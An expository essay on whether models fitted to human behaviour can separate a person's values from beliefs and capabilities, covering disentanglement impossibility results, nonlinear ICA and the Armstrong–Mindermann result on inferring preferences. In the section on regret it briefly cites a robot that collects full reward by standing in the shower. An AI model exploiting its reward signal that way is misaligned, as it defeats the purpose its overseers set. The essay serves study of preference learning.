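# Can values be separated from beliefs and capabilities in learned models of human behaviour?

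## What would it mean to separate values from beliefs and capabilities?

A learned model of human behaviour is a computer program fitted to records of what people have done. Given a description of a person and a situation, it returns the probability of each thing the person might do. Economists have built such models since the 1970s, often to study how people travel or what they buy. More recently, researchers have further trained large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on behavioural data to predict survey answers and other human responses. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for these newer models, defines the task as estimating the probability of a behaviour given the person's characteristics, the setting and any relevant general knowledge of human behaviour. Most earlier tests graded only the predicted behaviour.

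Behaviour has several causes. Someone who never visits a certain restaurant may dislike the food, think the place has closed, or keep meaning to go and forget. A model that predicts the absence well has to reflect all of these causes in some form. The question is whether the part of the model that represents what the person wants can be separated from the rest. Someone who only needs a forecast can ignore this question, but it matters to an economist who asks whether a new tax would leave people better off, and to anyone who builds an AI system meant to act on a person's behalf.

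### Value, belief and capability

From here on, a "value" is something a person wants. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) represents a value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. Values in this sense are facts about a person's psychology, not moral truths. People have values even about things they have never encountered. De Font-Reaulx's example is that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to act on that preference. Economists call a function that assigns such numbers to outcomes a utility function, and machine learning researchers usually call it a reward function.

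A belief is a probability that a person gives to a state of the world or a result of an action, and it can be wrong. De Font-Reaulx describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna, but his action is the same in both cases.

Capability is how reliably a person turns values and beliefs into good choices. It includes how far ahead the person plans, what the person attends to, and any systematic bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates this with two simulated diners. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and when she gets close to the doughnuts she goes in. She discounts hyperbolically, meaning that an outcome at delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth, where k sets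 how steep the discount is. A treat within reach therefore temporarily outweighs a better meal further on, which Alice did not foresee. Beth has similar preferences and knows the same facts, but she foresees the temptation and reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Even unlimited data on behaviour can reveal only the policy. A planner maps a reward function to a policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) put all of a person's rationality and bias into the planner. This includes beliefs, since they list false beliefs among the human limits the planner has to cover. For many purposes it is better to keep belief separate from the rest of the planner, because telling someone the correct opening hours helps if they had them wrong, but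 not if they already knew them and still went on the wrong day.

The vocabulary for describing the learning program comes from work on images. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2019) sets out the standard account. An unobserved process draws some latent factors, such as which objects are in a scene and where they are, and a second step produces the observation, here an image, from those factors. With human behaviour, the observation is a record of choices, and the latent factors are the person's values, beliefs and capabilities. A representation is the list of internal numbers that a trained model computes from its input. Nothing guarantees that any number in the list corresponds to any factor.

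### A dish that may be sold out

A small example shows the difficulty. A person is deciding whether to cross town for a dish that the restaurant may have run out of. The fare and effort of the trip amount to a known loss of c = 1, whether or not any of the dish is left. Eating the dish is worth v to the person, who believes the probability of finding it is p. Going therefore has an expected gain of pv − c, and staying at home has a gain of zero.

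People do not always take the better option, so the example needs a rule for errors. The usual one makes the log-odds of going, which is the logarithm of the probability of going divided by the probability of staying, equal to

β(pv − c).

Here β represents capability only in the narrow sense of how reliably a person chooses. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always takes whichever option looks better. Economists call this the logit rule, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax. Evans and colleagues also use it for their diners, including one who may not know that a noodle shop has closed. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers people's goals from their actions, calls β a rationality parameter and points out that the rule accounts only for errors without a pattern. It would cover Alice pressing the wrong lift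 button, but not the doughnuts.

Suppose the person goes on 88% of many similar evenings, a log-odds of 2. At least three quite different people could have produced that record.

| The person | β | p | v | Expected gain, pv − c | Log-odds | Probability of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, unsure of supply, keen | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Erratic, unsure of supply, very keen | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
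| Reliable, confident of supply, mildly keen | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

The three are observationally equivalent, meaning that the data are exactly as probable under each. For any positive β and p, the value v = (1 + 2/β)/p satisfies β(pv − 1) = 2 and so fits the data equally well. The data determine only β(pv − 1), not the three unknowns in it. Observing more evenings of the same kind would only make the estimate of that number more precise. Telling the three people apart requires an experiment that changes one term and leaves the others alone.

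The cost has to be known because it sets the unit for the example. If we multiply v and c by ten and divide β by ten, the first person has β = 0.2, v = 40 and c = 10. The log-odds are 0.2 × (0.5 × 40 − 10), which is still 2, and they would also stay the same for any other belief the person might hold. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, give the general rule that choice depends only on the worth of each option divided by the scale of the noise. With c fixed at 1, v = 4 means that the dish is worth four trips across town. Fixing c also gives β a meaning, because reliability can only be measured relative to some size of stake.

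This freedom of scale is harmless because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change the order of preference. But the rows of the table differ in more than scale. With the cost fixed, a dish worth 2.5 trips and a dish worth 6 reflect different preferences, which no change of units can make the same.

Assigning an evening at home a value of zero is also an assumption. If the person enjoys staying in, the value of doing so must be subtracted from the expected gain of going out, and an observer who ignores it will mistake that enjoyment for a weak appetite. Rawat and Rust use the term "anchor action" for an option whose reward the analyst takes as known. They warn that if this assumed reward is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong even when the model fits the observed choices perfectly.

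### What a good forecast can miss

Suppose the restaurant actually has the dish on only three evenings in ten, and the person finds this out. With p = 0.3 in each row, the keen person's expected gain falls to 0.2 and the very keen person's to 0.8, so both would still do better to go. The mildly keen person's gain is −0.25, so they would do better to stay in. The predicted probabilities of going are now 0.60 for the keen person, 0.69 for the very keen person and 0.38 for the mildly keen person.

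A model that stored only the log-odds of 2 predicted the person's choice on every past evening as well as any model could, but it has no information about what they would want if they were better informed. An assistant built on this model might infer that someone who goes out for this dish nearly every time loves it, and order them a taxi when they would rather stay at home if they knew the facts.

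Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, give an example of the same mistake in which a person walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed has to find another motive, and may conclude that the person likes walking. They also explain why predictive accuracy does little to guard against this mistake. If someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100, a model on which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time. A model that has the goal right but gets a few details of the plan wrong could easily score lower.

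A good fit is least informative in a case from Rawat and Rust, where the reward for each action is defined as the logarithm of its observed probability. For the dish, that gives about −0.13 for going and −2.13 for staying, and the logit rule, with its noise scale set to 1, turns these back into 88% and 12%. The fit is perfect because the "reward" is the behaviour written in different notation. When the odds of finding the dish change, the reward has to change too, although what someone wants should not depend on those odds. Economists try to recover actual preferences because they need answers about conditions that nobody has yet lived under. For example, Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little over time, so past data could not simply show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what car owners want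 and used the estimates to compute how they would respond to other tax rates.

Current predictors have this problem. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests two large pretrained models for tabular data, TabPFN and Mitra, on three sets of human choices. The two models predicted choices 3 to 14 percentage points more accurately than a standard logit model. But on a set of 6,362 choices among wearable devices, raising the price lowered TabPFN's predicted demand in only 40.8% of the test cases, and Mitra's in 45.6%. TabPFN's predictions also implied that buyers would have to be paid $10.50 to accept useful functions, whereas the logit model implied that they would pay $42.30 for them. I would not treat the logit figure as the truth, because that model's form forces demand to fall as price rises. But TabPFN's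 negative figure means it has plainly not captured what buyers want, however well it predicts which device they will choose.

Separating values from beliefs and capabilities would not settle every question about how to use them. De Font-Reaulx considers a person who likes smoking only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless, and asks whether an AI system should serve the want this person has or the one they would have with accurate beliefs. That is an ethical question, but it becomes a practical one only for a system that represents the want and the false belief separately.

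### Four meanings of "separated"

Researchers who say that a model separates values from beliefs and capabilities could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The least demanding sense of separation is that the value can be read out. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal numbers. To find v, researchers would train a probe on the representations of people whose v they already know, perhaps from a survey. If the probe works on new people, the representation contains information about v. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying neural networks, caution against concluding more. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property. If keen diners also tend to be optimistic about supply, for example, a probe for v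 may be reading p instead. The information may also be left over from an earlier stage of the computation and unused by later stages.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how wide this gap can be, using a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's internal activity into components. Removing components that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time. The figure was 6% for an equal number of components that only the probe relied on, and 1% for components chosen at random.

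A stronger claim is that the value has its own coordinates. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, v + p and v − p, where v is the value and p is the belief. A probe can recover the value perfectly by averaging them, yet both numbers change whenever the belief changes, so neither belongs to the value alone. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) splits disentanglement into separate properties. One is explicitness, which means that the representation keeps the information about the factors, as this one does. This representation lacks modularity, which requires each number to capture at most one factor, and compactness, which requires each factor to sit in a single number. Locatello and colleagues report no single accepted definition of a disentangled representation, but the shared intuition is that a change in one underlying factor should change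 only one part of the representation. Taking half the sum and half the difference as new coordinates would achieve this in the example, but choosing those combinations requires knowing what v and p are.

A still stronger claim is that changing the value's coordinates changes only the value. This runs in the opposite direction, from the representation to the predictions. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives a formal version, in which varying one learned factor must change the output exactly as varying the matching real factor would. If the value coordinate of the first person in the table is raised from 4 to 6, the log-odds of going should rise from 2 to 4, and the probability from 0.88 to 0.98. The model's forecast of what the person would pay for the dish should also rise, but its forecast of how they would answer "is it likely to be sold out?" should not change.

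The usual way to attempt this separation in a language model is steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal activations to change its output. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions for reading and changing two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three language models. They set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed unrelated text by the same amount. The best directions for reading a concept allowed for how much examples of the same kind differ. Steering worked better with directions closer to the plain difference between the averages of the two kinds, and the pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Neither concept is a human want, so the result doesn't show how far the two directions would diverge for values. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream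 Linear Steering* (2026) explains that steering also has side effects when several features share directions, because steering one feature inevitably disturbs the others.

Finally, the value may be identifiable, which means that the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to a harmless ambiguity such as scale. Identifiability is a property of the learning problem, so inspecting a single model cannot establish it. For example, a model might have three separate coordinates that hold β = 2, p = 0.5 and v = 4. A probe can read each one, and changing the value coordinate changes only the model's estimate of the value. If the actual person is the erratic one, with β = 1 and v = 6, the model passes every internal test but understates the value by a third. A second model, trained on the same records from a different random start, could separate the coordinates just as well, hold v = 2.5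 and make identical predictions. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data generally leave this kind of ambiguity unresolved unless the learner has inductive biases, which are assumptions that favour some explanations over others that fit equally well.

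## Why can unlabelled data not reveal the true factors?

The observer in the restaurant example knew the rule that turns values and beliefs into choices, but saw only one kind of choice. Suppose instead that a learning program has records rich enough that anyone who knew the rule could calculate each person's values and beliefs exactly, but the program has to discover the rule as well. Its data are unlabelled, meaning that no record includes the true values or beliefs of the person who produced it. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues applies to this situation.

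### One set of records, many sets of factors

Their theorem concerns d latent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), with d at least 2. The factors vary independently, so their joint probability density is the product of their separate densities. The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f with both of these properties:

- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j at almost every point u, so a change in any old factor changes every new one;
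- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u, so the new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones and are independent too.

If the true rule g produces the record x = g(z) from the factors z, then the rule "undo f, then apply g" produces the same record from the new factors f(z). A representation that separates the old factors mixes the new ones. The records are equally probable whether the old or the new factors are the true ones.

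The proof is short when there are two factors with bell-shaped distributions. Let v be a person's value for the dish and b the person's belief about supply, each rescaled so that the population has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If both are Gaussian and independent, their joint density is

(1/2π) exp(−(v² + b²)/2).

This depends only on v² + b², the squared distance from the centre, so the cloud of people is perfectly round. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

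s = (v − b)/√2,  t = (v + b)/√2.

Since s² + t² = v² + b² and rotation leaves areas unchanged, the density of s and t has the same formula as the density of v and b. So s and t are also independent standard Gaussians, but each depends on both the value and the belief. Rotating by any other angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees gives another such pair, so there are infinitely many.

The choice between these pairs matters when a person's beliefs change. Take a person with v = 1 and b = −1, who likes the dish more than most people do but doubts that the restaurant has any. A friend who works there tells them that it does, and b rises to 1. Only the belief has changed in the original factors, but in the rotated ones s has fallen from 1.41 to 0 and t has risen from 0 to 1.41. An analyst who took s for the value would conclude that learning the dish was available had reduced the person's liking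 for it to the average.

Beliefs and values need not be Gaussian, and a probability can't be, because it lies between 0 and 1. For other distributions, Locatello and colleagues first convert each factor separately to a Gaussian score. They take the share of the population below a person's number, then find the Gaussian score with the same share below it. They rotate the scores and undo both conversions. For example, a person at the 50th percentile for value and the 80th for belief has scores of 0 and 0.84. Rotation turns these into −0.60 and 0.60, which convert back to the 28th and 72nd percentiles. The new "value" and "belief" have the same distributions across the population as the real ones, but each mixes the real value and belief.

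More data would not help either. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinitely many observations.

### The older result about mixed signals

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen published the essential result in 1999, in their work on independent component analysis. This is a method for recovering independent sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. The problem can be solved when the mixing is linear, so that each recording is a weighted sum of the voices. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) restates the classical theorem that the sources are then identifiable up to order and scale, as long as at most one of them is Gaussian.

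Two independent factors with uniform distributions illustrate the exception. Plotted against each other, they fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, in which a point far to the right must be near the middle vertically, so the new coordinates are no longer independent. The corners show where the true axes are, but a Gaussian cloud is round and has no corners. The linear theory also covers groups of factors. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), if the groups are independent of each other, a learner can recover each group as a whole, though not the factors inside it. This would apply to a person's many values and many beliefs if the two groups were independent and behaviour were a weighted sum of them.

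When the mixing is nonlinear, the corners of the square no longer help identify the factors. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) works through one of Hyvärinen and Pajunen's constructions, which changes only the points within a circle inside the square. Each of these points is rotated about the circle's centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre and shrinks to zero at the circle's edge. Each thin ring of points only rotates, so the points remain evenly spread over the square and the new coordinates are as independent as the old ones. But inside the circle, each new coordinate depends on both of the original factors.

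Ghosh and colleagues needed the construction because Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan had claimed in a 2021 paper that factors could be identified from unlabelled data if the range of each factor did not depend on the others. The stirred square meets that condition, and Wang and Jordan added a further assumption to their theorem. Buchholz and colleagues note that stirring can leave the rule unchanged near the edges of the square, so a researcher who knew exactly how people with extreme wants and beliefs behave could still have the wrong factors for everyone else. The maps in the 2019 theorem mix every factor with every other almost everywhere, rather than only inside a circle.

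### Twelve thousand models

A theorem about all possible rules doesn't settle whether neural networks find the right factors in practice, and in 2019 many researchers hoped that they did. Locatello and colleagues tested six methods of the time, all variants of the variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image to a few numbers (here ten) and another rebuilds the image from them. Most of the variants push those numbers towards statistical independence. This can't be enough, because s and t in the rotation above are exactly as independent as v and b.

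The team trained each method at six strengths of this pressure, from 50 random starting points (seeds), on seven sets of images, which produced more than 12,000 models. The images showed simple objects, and the researchers knew their true factors, such as shape, size and position, so they could score how well each model had separated them. The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. With a lucky seed, a model trained with poor settings could score higher than one trained with good settings.

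The researchers also could not pick out the lucky runs without the true factors. Quantities that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilt its images, showed no consistent relation to the scores. They also tried reusing the settings that had scored best on labelled images. With a new seed, these settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones 80.7% of the time on the same images and the same measure of separation. The figure fell to 59.3% on different images, and to 54.9% on different images with a different measure, which is not much better than chance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight sets of images and reached the same conclusions.

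These were small networks trained on toy pictures, so we can't use their scores to predict what a large model trained on human behaviour would do. Choosing among runs would still be difficult, though, and it is harder with models of people. Anyone can see where the square is in a picture, but we have no comparable way to check which of two equally accurate models is right about what a person wants.

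### When keen people are also hopeful

We have so far assumed that the factors are independent, which describes people poorly. Someone who loves the dish has more reason to find out when the restaurant serves it, and may also be too ready to believe that it will be served. Value and belief would then be correlated across a population.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that if a model assumes independent factors, as the usual methods do, and the true factors are correlated, the model can match the distribution of the data perfectly only if its representation is entangled. For example, a model that gave foot length and body height separate, independent coordinates would overestimate how often tall people have tiny feet, and so would fit the data worse. The separated solution at least ties for the best fit when the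 true factors are independent, but when they are correlated, a method that assumes independence and looks for the best fit will tend to favour an entangled solution.

Suppose value v and belief b are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Then v + b has variance 3.6, v − b has variance 0.4, and the two are uncorrelated. Rescaled, they are independent standard Gaussians, one for general enthusiasm about the restaurant and one for how far liking exceeds expectation. A method that assumes independent factors could find this pair or any rotation of it, since all fit equally well, but no rotation gives back v and b, which are not independent. Letting the learner assume correlated factors would not help. If it accepts Gaussian factors with any correlation, almost any two weighted sums of v and b will fit, which adds more wrong answers.

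Träuble and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. Their study covered 4,260 models, many of them trained on images in which two chosen factors were correlated. In one set of images, object size rose with viewing angle. When the correlation was strong, the networks typically used one coordinate for size and angle rising together and another for small departures from that trend. A score for how entangled the two factors were reached 0.38 under the strongest correlation, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. It fell to 0.26 and then 0.13 as the correlation weakened, and to 0.08 without it. In two other sets of images, the score also rose with correlation but much less, from 0.11 to 0.17 in one and from 0.16 to 0.20 in the other. The problem did not show up in the usual measures, which average over all factors.

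The networks still contained the information. One of them could rebuild images with combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data. Given the true factors for just 100 images, a simple linear correction reduced the worst score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often separated the factors perfectly. These results suggest that a few trustworthy labels can help. For values, even a hundred would be hard to get, because a person's report of what they want is also behaviour, and beliefs and capability affect it too.

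### Would a restriction on the rule fit people?

The main reply to the theorem is that it allows any rule for turning factors into observations, and people surely don't behave according to just any rule. Locatello and colleagues accept this, noting that real processes may have a structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* likewise says that identifiability has to be recovered with "extra structure". The most common choice is an auxiliary variable, an extra observation that shifts the factors. Mathematicians have also found restrictions on the rule itself that make the factors identifiable without an auxiliary variable.

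The logit rule is a lenient test for these restrictions. Real people are more complicated, so a restriction that fails under this rule is unlikely to work for them. In the dish example, the log-odds of crossing town are β(pv − c), where β is reliability and p is the believed chance of finding the dish. A second choice is whether to buy the dish when it is already on the counter at price q. Belief about supply does not affect this choice, so the log-odds of buying are β(v − q).

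Buchholz and colleagues proved that the factors are identifiable if the rule is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles and so looks like a rotation with a change of scale near every point (they exclude Gaussian factors and some irregular distributions). A looser condition requires only that different factors push the observations in directions at right angles to each other. Under this condition they proved only a local result, that nobody can smoothly deform the true rule into a false one while keeping it fixed near the edges. Requiring only that the rule preserve volume is not enough, because stirring the factors together also preserves volume.

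The logit rule fails the right-angle condition, and therefore the conformal one too. For the reliable, keen diner with β = 2, p = 0.5 and v = 4, a small increase in the value moves the two log-odds in the proportions (1, 2), and a small increase in the belief moves them in the proportions (8, 0). The dot product of these directions is 1 × 8 + 2 × 0 = 8, but it would be zero if they were at right angles. The problem is general because wanting the dish more and being surer of finding it both push a person towards the restaurant. The effects on other choices would have to cancel this exactly for every person, and there is no reason to expect that.

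Sparsity looks like a more natural assumption. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, assume that each observed variable depends on only some of the factors. For every factor, there must be a set of observed variables that all depend on it and have no other factor in common. If the factors are also independent and the learner looks for the rule with the fewest connections, under mild further conditions it recovers the factors, except for their order and a possibly nonlinear change of scale in each. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the theorem to data with more observed variables than factors.

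If everyone were equally reliable, the two restaurant choices would come close to meeting this condition, because buying from the counter would depend only on the value, and a bet on whether the dish has sold out would depend only on the belief. But people differ in reliability, and β multiplies everything, so every choice that depends on the value also depends on capability. No set of choices therefore has only the value in common, and the condition would single out only capability, which the purchase and the bet share. Zheng and colleagues say that their condition fails for densely connected systems, such as a set of microphones so close together that each picks up nearly every animal in a safari park.

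A theorem in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) comes closest to fitting. It requires neither independent factors nor missing connections between factors and observations. Roughly, each factor must dominate at least two observations, raising one and lowering the other, and there must be at least twice as many observations as factors. In simulations with three factors, the average fit between recovered and true factors (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.90 with 40 observations, 0.71 with 10 and 0.55 with 3. Recovery was almost perfect on simulated data for 178 genes controlled by five regulators.

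Human choices could meet at least part of this condition. When the price of the dish on the counter equals what it is worth to the person, v − q is zero, so a small change in reliability does not affect the log-odds, while a small change in the value does. With a wide enough range of prices, each person would face some choice that the value dominates. Bets on supply could likewise provide choices that belief dominates. Capability would need tasks in which everyone wants the same thing and knows the same facts, such as picking the larger of two sums of money. The weak point is the assumption that one number, β, describes a person's reliability across all these tasks. Alice, who walked into the doughnut shop against her own plans, might never make a mistake with the sums of money. If capability is a long list of separate habits and biases, each one needs its own observations in which it dominates,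 and somebody has to think of them all in advance. Ordinary records of what people buy or click on were not designed to include such tasks.

The newest restriction combines a smooth rule with factors whose distributions have a sharp point. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, assume that the rule is real analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near each point, and that the factors are independent and share a known distribution with at least one kink, such as the sharp peak of the Laplace distribution. A smooth rule can neither create nor remove a kink, so the kinks mark the true axes, much as the corners of the square did. In simulations with 15 and 25 factors, the average correlation between learned and true factors was above 0.9 for Laplace factors and between 0.4 and about 0.5 for Gaussian ones. The correlation was as low as for Gaussian factors when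 the Laplace distribution had its tails cut off, although the theorem covers that case. On a bounded range, a smooth function can approximate the forbidden stirring arbitrarily closely.

The logit rule is as smooth as the theorem requires, but the assumptions about distributions are harder to accept. The distribution of values might have a kink, for instance if many people hardly care about the dish either way, but the theorem also requires kinks in the distributions of beliefs and capability, and requires all three factors to be independent. Manring and Huang also tried their method on the daily stock returns of 15 companies, the closest any of these tests comes to human behaviour. Ten models trained from different seeds learned factors with an average correlation of 0.87 between runs, compared with 0.52 when the models assumed Gaussian factors. This agreement is a useful check that needs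 no labels, but it shows only that the assumptions lead to one answer. Manring and Huang warn that a practitioner must already know something substantive about the rule to get the right answer.

All these theorems about the rule also assume that each observation is a smooth function of the factors, and that the factors can be recovered from the observations once the rule is known. Human records rarely meet these requirements. The log-odds of going is a smooth function of the factors, but the record contains only whether a person went or stayed at home. Estimating the probability of going takes many repetitions, during which the person must neither learn anything nor grow tired of the dish.

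I don't think any restriction known by 2026 is plausible for ordinary behavioural data, though Nguyen and Fu's might hold for a carefully designed set of tasks. Economists usually make a much stronger assumption by specifying the choice rule itself. If that rule is correct, it excludes every rotation and stirring that would change the rule. But the three diners who each went out on 88% of evenings all followed the same logit rule, so we could not tell them apart by knowing the rule.

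## Can behaviour alone separate values from capabilities?

The three diners who went out on 88% of evenings were hard to tell apart partly because the observer saw only one kind of choice. Armstrong and Mindermann remove that limit by considering an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They prove that even this observer can't work out what the person wants without assuming something about how well the person chooses.

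The setting has a list of states, a finite set of actions and known probabilities of moving from one state to another. The reward function R assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each state, and the policy π, which is deterministic here, assigns one action to each state. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the behaviour when p(R) = π. We assume for now that everyone knows the relevant facts, so the planner represents only capability.

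### Any reward function fits any policy

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

The problem doesn't depend on this planner, which looks contrived. A town with two states and two possible actions in each allows four policies. If each of the four state-action pairs has a reward of −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4⁸¹ planners. For any given reward function, exactly a quarter of these planners produce the observed policy. An observer who starts out treating all planners as equally likely, whatever the person wants, therefore learns nothing about the reward function from seeing the whole policy.

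To learn anything, the observer has to regard some planners as more probable than others, and can't get those probabilities from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. Armstrong also wrote an informal version, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. Introducing it, Rohin Shah asks whether machine learning could learn the biases and the reward together, and summarises the answer as "Not without more assumptions."

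Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Not knowing the scale of the reward function is harmless, and an observer who has seen too few environments can reduce the ambiguity by looking at more, if the person chooses optimally. Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result for a person who follows a softmax rule with a known discount rate in a known environment. The person's behaviour then determines the reward function up to a potential, which is an amount added to the reward on entering a state and subtracted on leaving it. That leaves far fewer possible reward functions than the theorem does.

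How much the observer can learn about values therefore depends on how much they assume about capability. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to choose well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, they can learn the preferred action in each state but not, in general, how the other actions compare. If the person follows the softmax rule, the observer can also use how often the person visited each state to bound the error in the inferred rewards. But that rule is a poor model of limited ability, because following it exactly requires knowing exactly what every action is worth.

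### Alice and the doughnuts again

Alice, the simulated diner who set off for a vegetarian café and ended up in a doughnut shop, faces two decisions. At a crossroads she can take the short route or the long one. The short route passes the doughnut shop, where she can go in or keep walking. Suppose the café meal is worth 1 to her by the short route and 0.9 by the long one, while a doughnut is worth 0.5. She takes the short route and goes into the shop, so she gets 0.5 when she could have had 1.

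The first row of the table is this intended explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann construct the next three from the policy alone and call them degenerate. The last row reverses the intended explanation. An assistant that accepted a row would try to maximise that row's reward for Alice.

| Explanation | What the planner does | Reward for short, long route | Reward for going in, walking past | What the assistant would have Alice do |
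|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Plans for the café but gives in to a treat within reach | 0, 0.9 | 0.5, 1 | Take the short route and walk past |
| Indifferent | Returns Alice's policy for any reward function | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Take the short route and go in |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Take the long route |
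| Negated | Does what the intended planner would do for the opposite reward function | 0, −0.9 | −0.5, −1 | Take the short route and go in |

All five rows predict the same behaviour. In the indifferent row, Alice wants nothing and acts out of habit. In the greedy row, she wants to do whatever she does, so none of her actions can be a mistake. The anti-greedy Alice dislikes everything she does and always picks the worst option. The negated Alice has the intended preferences reversed, and her planner reverses them again. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), which gives −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

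### How costly could the wrong explanation be?

Regret is the difference between the most reward a person could have got and what they did get. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound on regret that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). The original result concerns an AI system whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot that finds it always gets full reward for standing in the shower. The bound applies to any policy π that an assistant might follow when it has no idea which reward function is the right one:

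max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

So for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

The proof pairs each reward function with its negation. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether Alice has the intended rewards or the negated ones, and sends her to the café by the long route. Under the intended rewards she gets 0.9 instead of 1, a loss of 0.1. Under the negated rewards she gets −0.9 instead of the −0.5 a doughnut would have given her, a loss of 0.4. The two losses add up to 0.5, the gap between the best and worst outcomes. This total is the same whatever the assistant does, so at least one of the losses must be 0.25 or more. Applying the same reasoning to the reward function with the widest gap gives the general bound.

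*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that can move between two states, only one of which gives a reward. If the agent doesn't know which one, it can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half the attainable reward.

This bound is weaker evidence than it looks because it describes the worst case when every conceivable reward function is allowed. Everitt and colleagues call their own result unsurprising, since a signal that may be corrupted in any way has no connection to the truth. A reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) thought that extending the bound to human preferences had taken little work, and advised them to emphasise their claim about simplicity.

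### Why simplicity was supposed to help

Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the same data, and Occam's razor is the principle that they should prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't rule out the degenerate explanations, even though they look contrived.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in some programming language. Suppose the shortest program for Alice's entire policy, covering everything she would ever do, is a million bits long. Any program for a compatible planner and reward function can be turned into a program for the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program for the pair therefore cannot be much shorter than a million bits, because adding the instruction would then give a program for the policy shorter than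 the shortest one.

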